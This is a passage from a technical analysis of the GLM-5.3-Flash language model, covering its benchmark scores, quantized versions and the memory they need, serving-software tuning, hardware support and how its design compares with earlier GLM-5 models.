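| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2 | 41.0 |

For GLM-5.3, Z.ai ran Toolathlon through the benchmark's official evaluation service and averaged three runs, with one attempt per task in each. It used version 1.0.6 of AutomationBench, which fixes a fault with null values, so HelixML isn't alone in having trouble with them. Z.ai tells anyone reproducing its benchmark results to keep the effort at max, so the scores show little about tool use at `low`.

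Flash's AutomationBench score is well supported, since Z.ai's documentation gives the same number. The Toolathlon score is less certain because it would put Flash more than five points ahead of the larger GLM-5.3, and because the benchmark is missing from a list of scores that a Hugging Face contributor read from the chart in Flash's model card. CometAPI's other scores for Flash match that list, which makes a simple copying error less likely. But CometAPI's table gives GLM-5.2 a score of 20.4 on another agent test, Agents' Last Exam, while Z.ai's GLM-5.3 card gives GLM-5.2 a score of 23.8.

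## Fitting the model onto hardware

Flash does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 18 billion parameters, but it needs memory for all 321 billion of its own. The 16-bit weights take up 599 GiB and the official FP8 release 306 GiB. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, can shrink them further. LibertAI's 4-bit conversion takes 181 GiB, and the smallest file from vcruz305 takes 109 GiB, at 2.91 bits per parameter.

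LibertAI's conversion uses NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia. Four bits can represent only zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so the format also stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights. If the largest weight in a group is 0.12, a scale of 0.02 turns it into 6. A weight of 0.09 becomes 4.5 and rounds to 4, so the model uses 0.08 instead. With the scales, each weight takes 4.5 bits. LibertAI converted only the routed experts and left the other 9.67 billion parameters at 16 bits, which gives

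$$\frac{311.65 \times 4.5}{8} + 9.67 \times 2 = 194.6 \text{ billion bytes} = 181 \text{ GiB}$$

A similar conversion on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, takes 191 GiB because it also keeps the experts of the MTP layer at 16 bits.

### Which machines hold which version

The table shows how many GiB each device has left after an even split of the weights. That space has to hold the KV cache, the states of the linear layers and the software's working memory.

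| Machine | Memory per device | 16-bit | FP8 | 4-bit | 2.91-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × H200 | 131 | 56 | 93 | 108 | 117 |
| 4 × H200 | 131 | – | 55 | 86 | 104 |
| 8 × H100 | 80 | 5 | 42 | 57 | 66 |
| 4 × H100 | 80 | – | 4 | 35 | 53 |
| 4 × RTX PRO 6000 | 93 | – | 17 | 48 | 66 |
| 2 × DGX Spark | 121 | – | – | 30 | 67 |
| 1 × DGX Spark | 121 | – | – | – | 12 |

A million-token text needs about 7 GiB on each card with an 8-bit cache and 13 GiB with a 16-bit cache, so the entries of 4 and 5 GiB are too small to be useful.

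The conversion's Hugging Face page lists a minimum of five 80 GB GPUs for the FP8 weights and three for the conversion's 191 GiB of 4-bit weights. But tensor parallelism normally gives each GPU the same number of attention heads, and 64 heads can't be split evenly among five or three GPUs, so the practical minimums are eight and four. The conversion's creator tested it on four H100s. These GPUs can't do 4-bit arithmetic, so the software expands the weights to 16 bits before multiplying. Versions that also reduce the activations (the numbers passing through the network) to 4 bits need Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs.

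A single DGX Spark can run the 109 GiB file. vcruz305 measured 27 tokens per second with drafting, but with a context window of only 2,048 tokens. Classmethod's *I tested the practical boundary by running 320B GLM-5.3-Flash* reports that one version loaded but left no room for other programs, and it used smaller versions for the main evaluation.

### What the smaller versions lose

At 4 bits, the loss in quality is hard to detect in benchmarks. NVIDIA (2026) compared its own 4-bit version with the 16-bit original on six tests. Three scores rose and three fell, and the largest change was a 1.5-point increase on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The score on AA-LCR, a long-context test, stayed at 71%. NVIDIA's recommended settings include an 8-bit cache, but the company doesn't say whether it used one in the tests.

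Another 4-bit version, from RadixArk (2026), completed 83.1% of the programming tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 82.6% for the 16-bit model in NVIDIA's test. The two companies may have used different test programs, so the comparison is rough.

Measurements on individual tokens are more sensitive. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models locally, reports in its guide to *GLM-5.3-Flash* how often each compressed version's most likely next token matches the original's. AesSedai, a Hugging Face user, measured the increase in perplexity. Both also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original's predictions.

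| Bits per parameter | Size (Unsloth) | Same most likely token (Unsloth) | Divergence (Unsloth / AesSedai) | Increase in perplexity (AesSedai) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 224 GiB | 94% | 0.027 / 0.028 | 0.6% |
| 5.0 | 186 GiB | 92% | 0.049 / 0.050 | 1.8% |
| 3.9–4.0 | 146 GiB | 88% | 0.117 / 0.117 | 7.0% |
| 3.0–3.1 | 112 GiB | 82% | 0.284 / 0.283 | 23% |
| 2.7–2.8 | 101 GiB | 78% | 0.380 / 0.375 | 33% |
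| 2.3 | 87 GiB | 71% | 0.670 / – | – |

The two sets of files give similar results, so a file's size seems to matter more than who made it. The loss grows quickly below about 4 bits. Unsloth calls its smallest version "1-bit", but the file averages 2.3 bits per parameter because the label doesn't apply to every part of the model.

Several continuations are often equally good, so a quantized model can choose a different token from the original without making a mistake. This is probably why a 4-bit model can match the original on benchmarks. Neither Unsloth nor AesSedai reports benchmark scores for the versions at 3 bits or less, but a 23% increase in perplexity is large enough to expect some loss of quality.

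Quantization saves more memory than deleting experts. Unsloth's 3.7-bit version and OpenMOSE's smaller model both match the original on 86% of tokens, but Unsloth's saves 77% of the 16-bit size and OpenMOSE's saves about a fifth. However, the two developers used different test texts.

*GLM-5.3-Flash AJ-IQ2_XXS, 87.3G, 2.18 bpw* describes an even smaller file that runs on a home computer with a 24 GB graphics card and 64 GB of RAM. Its perplexity is 2.49 times the original model's, so a smaller model at higher precision may be a better choice for such a machine.

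### Dividing memory between two pools

After loading the weights, a server divides most of the remaining memory into two pools. One holds the KV cache of the sparse layers, and the other holds the states of the linear layers. Each state takes about 141 MiB. The server fixes the split when it starts, so when one pool fills up, the server can't give it unused space from the other.

If the state pool is too small, the server can't run as many requests at once, even when the KV pool has free space. At startup, SGLang may lower its limit on concurrent requests, and requests beyond that limit have to wait. If the KV pool is too small, the server has to discard the caches of earlier conversations. When a user returns to one, the server must process its history again, so the share of input read from the cache falls and the wait for the first token grows.

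SGLang controls the split with a ratio of state memory to cache memory. The default for Flash is 0.25, which favours long conversations with agents. On some GPUs, SGLang's high-throughput settings use 0.9, because many short requests need more states and less cache. HelixML's server also had a ratio of about 0.9, although it ran only four requests at once. With a ratio of 0.25, it would have had about 230 states instead of 543, and a cache of about 4.6 million tokens instead of 3 million.

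HelixML's measurements also give a rough rule for choosing the ratio. On its four GPUs, a state takes about 37 MB per card and a cached token about 7,400 bytes. If each request needs five states, as SGLang seems to assume, both pools fill up together at

$$\text{ratio} \approx \frac{5 \times 37{,}000{,}000}{7{,}400 \times L} \approx \frac{25{,}000}{L}$$

where $L$ is the average number of cached tokens per request. The ratio of 0.9 therefore suits requests of about 28,000 tokens, and 0.25 suits requests of about 100,000. With eight GPUs, the right ratio would be about half as large, because the GPUs divide each state among themselves but each keep a full copy of the cache. SGLang provides a tool that calculates the ratio from the user's own request lengths and the pool sizes in the startup log.

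### SGLang's test on four B300s

On four Nvidia B300 GPUs, SGLang's developers tested the split with long agent conversations. Lowering the ratio from 0.9 to 0.5 increased the cache from 13.92 million to 17.62 million tokens and reduced the number of saved states from 1,626 to 1,144. Each state given up made room for about 7,700 tokens.

With 64 clients, the tuned server processed 26.3% more tokens per second in total and generated 35.6% more output. The share of input read from the cache rose from 87.0% to 92.1%, so the share processed from scratch fell by about 39%.

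The memory split alone doesn't account for the gain, because the developers also changed two other settings. One is the interval between prefill steps, and the other is a cap that apparently limits how many saved states the server keeps for one conversation. SGLang's additional runs help separate the effects.

| Prefill interval | Ratio of states to cache | Cap on saved states | Total tokens per second |
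|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | none | about 179,700 |
| 1 | 0.9 | none | 184,053 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 166,257 |
| 1 | 0.5 | none | 190,659 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 227,019 |

Moving memory to the cache raised throughput by 37% with the cap but only 3.6% without it. The cap lowered throughput at the higher ratio. A likely explanation is that a larger cache can hold more conversations, but the server can resume them only if the smaller state pool also has room for a state from each one.

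The total also includes input read from the cache, which takes little computation to process. The tuned server generated 1,642 output tokens per second, less than 1% of the total. The test fixed the speculative acceptance length at 3.5 tokens per pass instead of measuring it, so the absolute speeds could be higher than those of a real service. The developers ran each configuration once, for 15 minutes. With only four clients, the tuning raised total throughput by 2.9% but increased the median wait for the first token from 126 to 136 milliseconds. It is therefore mainly useful for busy servers.

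### Why the first servers failed

The model's files contain arrays of numbers and a list of layers, but not fast programs for running them on a particular chip. Engineers have to write these programs, called kernels, for each combination of layer type, number format and chip. Flash combined several layer types in a new way, and in the first days some of the necessary kernels were missing.

vLLM failed to start on HelixML's RTX PRO 6000 cards with either an 8-bit or a 16-bit cache, because it had no suitable kernel for them that handled sparse attention without position encoding. The cards belong to the Blackwell generation, but they lack some processor instructions found in the data-centre chips that the early launch guides were written for.

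SGLang needed several changes before it could run the model. Other users who tried the FP8 weights on the same cards had to turn off an optimisation that relied on an instruction the cards lack, and shrink a decoding step to fit the small on-chip memory. With the 4-bit weights, the loading program treated some of the linear layers' 16-bit arrays as packed 4-bit experts and reserved the wrong amount of space for them. HelixML got the model running with a small third-party project that replaced six of SGLang's files, but the company decided not to use the project in production because it had no detectable licence.

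*GLM-5.3-Flash-W4A16* describes an SGLang bug that made quantized versions generate fluent nonsense endlessly unless the operator turned off a setting that runs the shared expert together with the routed ones. Checking that the server responds would not reveal this bug. In *Updated SGLang Docker Image for GLM-5.3-Flash*, the release team replaced its first SGLang software image and apologised for the errors.

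With Unsloth's first version for llama.cpp, the smallest file generated 63 tokens per second on a B200 at short context lengths, but only 21 after 65,536 tokens. After Unsloth improved the code in early September, it generated 49 tokens per second at that length. The model hadn't changed, so most of the initial slowdown came from the code, not the attention design.

### Support in late 2026

The current guides for vLLM and SGLang cover most recent data-centre hardware.

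| Hardware | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | yes, with a 16-bit cache | yes, with a 16-bit cache by default |
| Nvidia B200, B300, GB200 and GB300 | yes | yes, with an 8-bit cache by default |
| AMD MI355X | yes | yes |
| AMD MI300X and MI325X | not listed | yes |
| Google TPU7x | not listed | settings for one short request at a time |
| Huawei Atlas 800I A2 | two servers | not listed |
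| Huawei Atlas 800I A3 | one server | yes |
| Huawei Ascend 950 series | 950PR on one server; 950DT experimental | yes |

"Yes" doesn't always mean the developers have measured the exact configuration. SGLang labels its settings as verified or not verified, and operators should check the label before relying on them. Neither guide gives specific settings for the RTX PRO 6000.

The model is still getting faster on hardware that could already run it. vLLM now offers special decoding code for four GB300s that cuts the time per token for a single request from 5.15 to 2.93 milliseconds, raising the speed from about 194 to 341 tokens per second. With 64 requests, the time per token falls less, from 13.9 to 12.0 milliseconds.

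Huawei's chips need more preparation. The vLLM guide for Ascend, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, uses separate weights for the A2 and A3 in the W8A8 format, which uses 8 bits for both weights and activations. The 950PR can run the official FP8 weights, and vLLM regroups their scale factors as it loads them.

For larger services, the guide assigns prefill and decode to separate A3 servers, each with 16 logical devices. The prefill server divides its devices into two groups of eight, and the decode server uses eight groups of two. Smaller groups save memory in decode because each device in a group stores a copy of the cache for every text the group handles, so a group of two stores two copies per text instead of eight.

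This setup scored 89.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 78.4% on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images. NVIDIA's results for the 16-bit model were 92.2% on the Diamond version of GPQA and 76.9% on MMMU-Pro. The tests had different output limits, so the scores don't show whether 8-bit arithmetic reduced accuracy. The guide gives no speed measurements.

### Z.ai's own service on Chinese chips

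In its documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, Z.ai describes memory capacity and bandwidth as the main limits of the Chinese chips it uses, especially for prompts of up to a million tokens. Flash suits these chips fairly well because it reads few parameters per token for its size and has a much smaller cache than GLM-5.3. But the whole model must still fit in memory, and Z.ai built its own engine on top of SGLang to save more of it.

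The largest saving comes from W8A8, which uses 8 bits for both weights and activations. Z.ai doesn't name its chips, but with 64 GB chips like those in the Atlas 800I A2, the 16-bit weights would need at least eleven chips and the 8-bit weights about six, before counting the cache. Having both weights and activations in 8 bits also lets the chips multiply in 8-bit arithmetic, which is usually faster. Z.ai stores parts of the cache in INT8, FP8 and BF16, but doesn't say which parts use which format.

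The engine divides the heads of the linear layers among the chips in one server. With eight chips, each would hold an eighth of every state, or about 18 MiB. The engine divides the model's output table the same way.

Z.ai names two other techniques, ReplaySSM and Layer Split, but doesn't explain them. ReplaySSM may recompute states from recent inputs instead of storing many copies, which would fit Z.ai's remark about using extra computation to save bandwidth. Layer Split may store the caches of different layers on different chips. This interpretation fits the Chinese announcement, as printed by DoNews, better than the English one. The Chinese text mentions using communication to save memory, while the English text has "bandwidth" in the same place.

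Z.ai runs image encoding, prefill and decode on separate pools of chips. This suits the steps' different demands, since encoding and prefill mostly need arithmetic, while decode mostly needs memory bandwidth. However, the prefill pool must send each text's cache and state to the decode pool. For 200,000 tokens with an 8-bit cache, this is about 1.3 GB. The transfer would be several times larger for GLM-5.3, whose cache is bigger than Flash's.

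These changes tripled end-to-end serving performance compared with Z.ai's first version on the same chips. An agent running GLM-5.3 helped by working on kernels and looking for bottlenecks. But Z.ai does not report the first version's speed, and a threefold gain over unoptimised software is less impressive than one over a well-tuned system.

The size of the cluster is also uncertain. Z.ai writes of "tens of thousands" of accelerators, while the Chinese news outlet 晚点LatePost reports more than 100,000 in *智谱推出对标DeepSeek的轻量旗舰模型，由10万国产卡支持*. The two figures may refer to different things, such as chips in use and chips available, but neither Z.ai nor LatePost says so. LatePost names Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon as possible suppliers, and Zhipu did not comment on this.

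晚点LatePost also reports more than 50 trillion tokens of traffic in five days of the anonymous test. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is about 1,160 tokens per second per chip, counting both input and output. This is a poor measure of what the chips can do, because they may have been idle much of the time and the cluster may have grown after the test.

Z.ai claims that its hardware efficiency and cost per token are comparable to those of "mainstream NVIDIA GPUs". It doesn't name the Chinese chips or the Nvidia GPUs, or give throughput, power use or hardware prices. The low API price doesn't prove the claim, since a company can sell below cost to win customers. There appear to be no later measurements of Z.ai's service that would test the claim. Anyone with an Atlas 800I A3 could at least run that machine with vLLM's published settings and compare its speed in tokens per second and its price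 with those of an H200 server at the same context length.

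## Comparing it with earlier GLM-5 models

Flash has less than half as many parameters as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released ten weeks earlier, but it beats GLM-5.2 on all six coding and agentic benchmarks in Z.ai's launch comparison. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture as GLM-5.2 and improved on it by about as much as Flash did on several of these tests, so Flash's new architecture may not be the reason for its gains.

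### From GLM-4.5 to GLM-5

Z.ai compares Flash's size with GLM-4.5's, which predates the GLM-5 series. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters, slightly more than Flash, but it uses 32 billion of them for each token and has 92 layers. It uses grouped-query attention, in which each layer's 96 query heads share eight sets of stored keys and values.

GLM-5 followed on 11 February 2026, according to the blog post *GLM-5: China's First Public AI Company Ships a Frontier Model*. It has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them per token. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 experts, compared with 160 in GLM-4.5. Its context window is about 200,000 tokens.

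Z.ai first trained GLM-5 with full attention over compressed latent vectors and converted it to sparse attention near the end. According to *GLM-5*, the conversion took 1,000 warm-up steps and then 20 billion tokens of training, while DeepSeek used 943.7 billion tokens for its own model. At 128,000 tokens, the sparse base model scored 86.0 on SQuAD, a reading test, compared with 79.7 for the full-attention model. It scored lower on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, with 63.0 compared with 66.3. The developers call sparse attention "lossless by construction", which is too strong for a method that reads only 2,048 tokens at a time, although their measured losses are small.

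Sparse attention also made reinforcement learning unstable. Some fast routines for picking the highest-scoring tokens can return slightly different selections for the same input. With these routines, the model's performance collapsed after a few training steps. Z.ai switched to a slower routine that always gives the same result, and it stopped training the indexer during reinforcement learning.

*GLM-5* gives the model's layer count as 80 in the text, but its table of dimensions lists 78 layers (3 dense and 75 mixture-of-experts) plus one MTP layer. SemiAnalysis also gives 78, from the configuration file. The parameter count confirms this, since each mixture-of-experts layer has about 9.9 billion parameters and two more would bring the total to about 764 billion. The 80 is probably rounded.

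A note on the same table is also misleading. According to the note, the totals include the MTP layer but leave out the tables of token vectors. Counting that way gives the correct total of 355 billion parameters for GLM-4.5. For GLM-5 it gives 752 billion instead of the headline 744 billion, which apparently leaves out the MTP layer and includes the token tables.

### GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and IndexShare

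systems-analysis.ru's *GLM (Zhipu AI)* dates GLM-5.1 to 7 April and describes it as an update for long programming tasks, with the same 200K context window as GLM-5. SemiAnalysis lists the same number of layers and experts for both models.

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June with a one-million-token context window, an updated MTP layer and IndexShare, which lets the model run fewer indexers. According to NVIDIA, Z.ai developed GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.1, and it accepts only text as input. NVIDIA's page wrongly expands DSA as "Dense-Sparse-Alternating"; it stands for DeepSeek Sparse Attention.

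IndexShare uses a method from *IndexCache*, a paper by researchers at Tsinghua University and Z.ai. The method relies on adjacent layers selecting many of the same tokens, with an overlap the researchers measured at 70 to 100%. In GLM-5.2, one layer in each group of four runs an indexer, and the next three reuse its list of selected tokens. Each layer still has its own latent vectors and computes its own attention weights over the listed tokens.

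Simply deleting three quarters of the indexers from a finished model works badly. The researchers tried this on GLM-5 and averaged its scores on five long-context tests. One of these, GraphWalks, makes the model follow links through a large network described in the prompt.

| Indexers kept in GLM-5 | Average of five tests | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 92.7 |
| One in four, evenly spaced | 72.7 | 74.9 |
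| One in four, positions chosen by search | 78.0 | 90.3 |

The search starts with all the indexers and repeatedly removes the one whose absence harms next-token prediction least. It recovers most of the quality because some layers depend on their own indexer much more than other layers do.

Training can achieve the same result without a search. Each remaining indexer learns to match the average attention of all the layers it serves, and those layers adapt to a shared list. In a 30-billion-parameter model, evenly spaced indexers trained this way averaged 50.6 on the long-context tests, compared with 51.0 with an indexer in every layer. GLM-5.2's regular pattern suggests that Z.ai used this approach, since evenly spaced indexers did much worse without this training.

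Removing three quarters of the indexers saves a lot of time on long prompts. The 30-billion-parameter model processed a 200,000-token prompt in 10.7 seconds instead of 19.5, and it generated 86 tokens per second instead of 58. For GLM-5, the researchers report a speed-up of at least 1.3 times beyond 100,000 tokens.

Sharing one list still makes the selection slightly less accurate. *LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shares a compressed cache between the indexers of a group but lets each layer make its own selection from it. Without retraining, this captured up to 3.28 percentage points more of the attention weight than IndexCache did on DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.

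Flash keeps GLM-5.2's repeating pattern of four layers. In GLM-5.2, three layers in each group reuse the tokens selected by the group's indexer. Flash replaces these three with linear-attention layers, which need neither a list of tokens nor a growing cache.

### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August and differs from GLM-5.2 only in its post-training. The model card *GLM-5.3* reports a score of 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of hard command-line tasks, up from 4.6 for GLM-5.2.

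The model is also much better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software. In ExploitGym, it solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, while GLM-5.2 solved 29. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of this risk. The weights are now on Hugging Face.

GLM-5.3 also dropped GLM-5's option to turn reasoning off for individual messages and added the low effort level, which GLM-5.2 lacks.

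### The designs side by side

The table puts the GLM-5 models in two columns because GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.3 each have the same design as the model before. The cache sizes are calculated from the models' dimensions and include the indexer keys.

| | GLM-4.5 | GLM-5 and 5.1 | GLM-5.2 and 5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 355 billion | 744 billion | 744 billion | 320 billion |
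| Active parameters | 32 billion | 40 billion | 40 billion | 18 billion |
| Active share | 9.0% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Layers | 92 | 78 | 78 | 45 |
| Width (numbers per token vector) | 5,120 | 6,144 | 6,144 | 4,096 |
| Experts per layer | 160 | 256 | 256 | 288 |
| Inner width of an expert | 1,536 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Attention | grouped-query | sparse, an indexer in every layer | sparse, an indexer for every four layers | 34 linear layers, 11 sparse |
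| Cache per token at 16 bits | 377 KB | 110 KB | 95 KB | 12 KB |
| Context window | 128K | 200K | 1M | 1M |
| Inputs | text | text | text | text, images, video |
| Training tokens | 23 trillion | 28.5 trillion | 28.5 trillion, plus an undisclosed amount | 30 trillion |
| Licence (GLM-5 series) | – | MIT | MIT for 5.2, a restricted licence for 5.3 | MIT |

GLM-5's 28.5 trillion training tokens include about 1.5 trillion from mid-training on longer texts. Z.ai describes Flash's 30 trillion tokens as a pre-training corpus, so GLM-5's 27 trillion pre-training tokens may be the fairer comparison.

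IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, notes that GLM-5.3's licence has a revenue condition, while Flash's MIT licence has none. A company that wants to sell a service using GLM-5.3 should read the terms first.

Z.ai says Flash is its first natively multimodal GLM-5 model, but systems-analysis.ru lists GLM-5V-Turbo, one of the series' hosted variants, dated 1 April, as a "native multimodal agent model". Z.ai's claim would still be true if GLM-5V-Turbo gained vision only after its base training.

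### Where the savings come from

Flash uses almost the same share of its parameters for each token as GLM-5 does. Both models also use nine experts per token in each mixture-of-experts layer, including the shared one, and their experts have the same inner width. These factors cancel when we compare the expert parameters that process one token:

$$\frac{75 \times 9 \times 3 \times 6{,}144 \times 2{,}048}{42 \times 9 \times 3 \times 4{,}096 \times 2{,}048} = \frac{75}{42} \times \frac{6{,}144}{4{,}096} \approx 1.79 \times 1.5 \approx 2.7$$

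GLM-5 uses 25.5 billion expert parameters per token, and Flash uses 9.5 billion. The whole difference comes from Flash's fewer layers and narrower token vector, not from the slightly larger choice of experts.

Sparser experts do account for much of the saving relative to GLM-4.5. The two models are about the same size, but GLM-4.5 uses 9 of 161 experts per layer, while Flash uses 9 of 289, counting the shared expert in both. Z.ai had already made that change in GLM-5, and Flash applies it to a smaller model.

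Flash also saves on attention. GLM-5's attention matrices and indexers have about 13.6 billion parameters, compared with roughly 6 billion for the corresponding part of Flash. The gap widens on long texts, since Flash needs 3.01 times less attention compute and 4.44 times less cache per layer than GLM-5.3. The savings over GLM-4.5 are even larger. At its limit of 128K tokens, GLM-4.5 needs a 46 GiB cache, while Flash needs about 12 GiB for a text eight times as long.

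A smaller active parameter count also reduces the computation needed for training. The usual estimate is six operations per active parameter for each training token, which gives $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations for Flash, $6.8 \times 10^{24}$ for GLM-5 and $4.4 \times 10^{24}$ for GLM-4.5. By this estimate, which leaves out attention over long texts and the vision encoder, Flash took about half as much computation to train as GLM-5.

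### Scores against GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.8

Z.ai gives some of Flash's results in its documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, and shows others only in a chart. A contributor read the numbers off the chart and recorded them in *Add evaluation results* on Hugging Face. Except for the Z.ai Code Bench scores, the other models' results come from the GLM-5.3 model card.

| Test | Flash | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
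|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 63.4 | 46.2 | 66.9 | 58.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 84.3 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 85.0 |
| Z.ai Code Bench (private coding tasks) | 29.0 | 23.4 | 34.5 | 29.5 |
| AutomationBench v1.0.6 (online business software) | 48.8 | 26.2 | 48.2 | 41.0 |
| Agents' Last Exam (agent tasks) | 26.3 | 23.8 | 28.5 | 25.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 55.3 | 54.7 | 62.5 | 57.9 |
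| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, Elo rating) | 1773 | 1508 | 1769 | 1588 |

For DeepSWE, Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in a small agent program called mini-swe-agent, with a six-hour limit and the same context limit as Flash. Code Bench ran inside Claude Code.

Flash's lead over GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is doubtful, and the two models may be level. According to SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.2 scores 81.0 with an agent program called Terminus-2 and 82.7 with Claude Code. The 16-bit version of Flash scored 82.6 in NVIDIA's test.

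The Humanity's Last Exam scores also need care, because the other three models could use tools and the list of Flash's scores doesn't say whether Flash could. It probably could, since Z.ai used the same 300,000-token context limit for Flash as for GLM-5.3's run with tools.

GDPval-AA is the most independent result in the table, since Artificial Analysis runs it. The test ranks models by comparing their work in pairs. On the usual Elo scale, Flash's 265-point lead over GLM-5.2 means its work should win about 82% of comparisons between the two. Its four-point lead over GLM-5.3 is practically a tie.

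Z.ai describes Flash as "approaching Claude Opus 4.8 overall", which is modest given that Flash is ahead on four of these seven tests. Flash trails by half a point on Code Bench, but Z.ai doesn't publish the number of tasks, so readers can't tell whether the gap is meaningful. Code Bench is also weaker evidence than a public benchmark because Z.ai designed it and chose the tasks.

### What the scores can say about the architecture

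GLM-5.3 is a useful control because it differs from GLM-5.2 only in post-training. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3 gained 20.7 points over GLM-5.2, while Flash gained 17.2. GLM-5.3 gained 22.0 points on AutomationBench and 261 on GDPval-AA, compared with 22.6 and 265 for Flash. Better post-training alone can therefore produce improvements about as large as Flash's. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and Flash twelve days apart, so they may well share much of their post-training data.

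Humanity's Last Exam is an exception, with GLM-5.3 gaining 7.8 points and Flash only 0.6. The difference may have more to do with how the models search for information and use tools than with how many facts a model with 744 billion parameters can store. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, DeepLearning.AI gives 91.7% for GLM-5.3, no better than Flash's 92.2% in NVIDIA's test.

Scores for the base models are better evidence because they exclude the effects of post-training. Z.ai published such a comparison with the launch and concluded that Flash's base model "remains competitive with GLM-5-Base across most benchmarks". Flash therefore roughly matches GLM-5 before post-training and takes a large lead only afterwards.

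"Competitive" also means different things for different subjects, because GLM-5's base model is stronger in some than in others. It beats GLM-4.5's base model on ten of the 14 tests in the GLM-5 report and loses on the other four.

| Base-model test | GLM-4.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.0 | 36.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 86.1 | 88.3 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 78.1 | 87.0 |
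| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.4 | 68.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 61.0 | 56.4 |

It would be impressive for a model with 18 billion active parameters to match GLM-5 in programming. Matching it in mathematics would be less impressive, because GLM-5 does worse there than GLM-4.5.

Z.ai originally added that Flash's base model outperforms GLM-4.5's overall, but the current documentation omits that claim. This probably isn't a retraction, since Z.ai has removed the name GLM-4.5 from the whole passage. It kept the size comparison, "320B vs. 355B", without saying which model has 355 billion parameters.

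If Z.ai's summary is right, Flash reached about GLM-5's base quality with half the training computation. That would be a real gain in efficiency, but we can't tell how much of it came from the architecture, because Z.ai also changed the training data, adding images and what it calls an optimized corpus. Many common base-model tests also use short prompts, where any weakness in the mix of linear and sparse attention would have little effect.

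An ablation, an experiment that changes one part and keeps everything else the same, could separate these causes, but Z.ai's documentation describes none for Flash. The company's closest ablation is in the GLM-5 report, and its result was unfavorable to linear attention. The developers took a 9-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, replaced half of its attention layers with linear attention, and trained it on another 190 billion tokens. They tested Gated DeltaNet, a forerunner of the linear attention in Flash, and their own simplified version of it.

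| Change in score at 128K tokens, compared with full attention | Gated DeltaNet | Simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| RULER (retrieval) | −11.3 | −8.3 |
| MRCR (retrieval from long conversations) | −5.2 | −4.1 |
| RepoQA (finding code in a repository) | −9.7 | −7.3 |
| HELMET-ICL (learning from examples in the prompt) | −2.5 | +4.5 |

The developers concluded that such methods have "an inherent accuracy gap on fine-grained retrieval tasks", and they chose sparse attention for every layer of GLM-5. Six months later, Z.ai used linear attention in three quarters of Flash's layers.

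There are good reasons why Flash might avoid these losses. The developers partly blame them on converting a finished model, whereas Z.ai says it trained Flash's base model from scratch. Flash's linear attention also did better than Gated DeltaNet in Moonshot's tests. On the other hand, Flash has no full attention layers, while the experiment kept full attention in half the layers. Training two small models on the same data, one with GLM-5's layout and one with Flash's, and comparing them on RULER and RepoQA would settle much of the question.

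### Independent results and the position in December 2026

At launch, Flash scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number. GLM-5.3 scored 60, according to news.baeke.info (2026). DoNews reports that Flash's score matched Claude Opus 4.8's, and a South China Morning Post article cited by IntuitionLabs ranks Flash tenth in the world.

Flash's score on the same index has dropped from 57 to 28 because Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.1.1 to version 5.0.2, which has nine evaluations, including harder ones such as Terminal-Bench 4.1. Flash still scores above the median for comparable open-weight models, which is 23 on the new version. The average cost per task rose from $0.045, with a launch discount, to $0.58, mostly because the new evaluations require much more work per task.

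Claude Opus 5 had already succeeded Claude Opus 4.8 when Flash came out. Yicai Global's *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* reports that Opus 5 led Terminal-Bench 3.0 with 42.7%, compared with 28.3% for GLM-5.3. Flash matched Opus 4.8, so it was about one generation behind the best closed models in August, and the gap has probably grown since.

Public rankings show the same movement. In Text Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, GLM-5 ranked 11th in February with a rating of 1452. The specification page *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists Flash with a higher rating, 1475, but in 40th place. Ratings from different months aren't strictly comparable because the set of models changes, but a rating that would have put a model near the top in February no longer does.

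The same page ranks Flash 22nd for agentic coding on LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly replaces its questions, but 51st for the LiveBench average. That fits Z.ai's emphasis on programming agents.

People sometimes also cite the model's anonymous test, under the name Ox Alpha, as independent evidence. Qubrid, a company that hosts models, argues that developers had formed a view of the model before they knew who made it. Anonymity does remove any bias from the name, but the model was also free, so its popularity is weaker evidence of its quality than blind votes are.

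### When GLM-5.3 is still the better choice

GLM-5.3 is still stronger than Flash at difficult programming. It completes about a fifth more of the tasks on Code Bench and leads on DeepSWE and the two general agent tests that depend most on long programming sessions, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Agents' Last Exam. It is also the safer choice for research questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam, and for authorised security work, where it has published results and Z.ai's documentation gives none for Flash.

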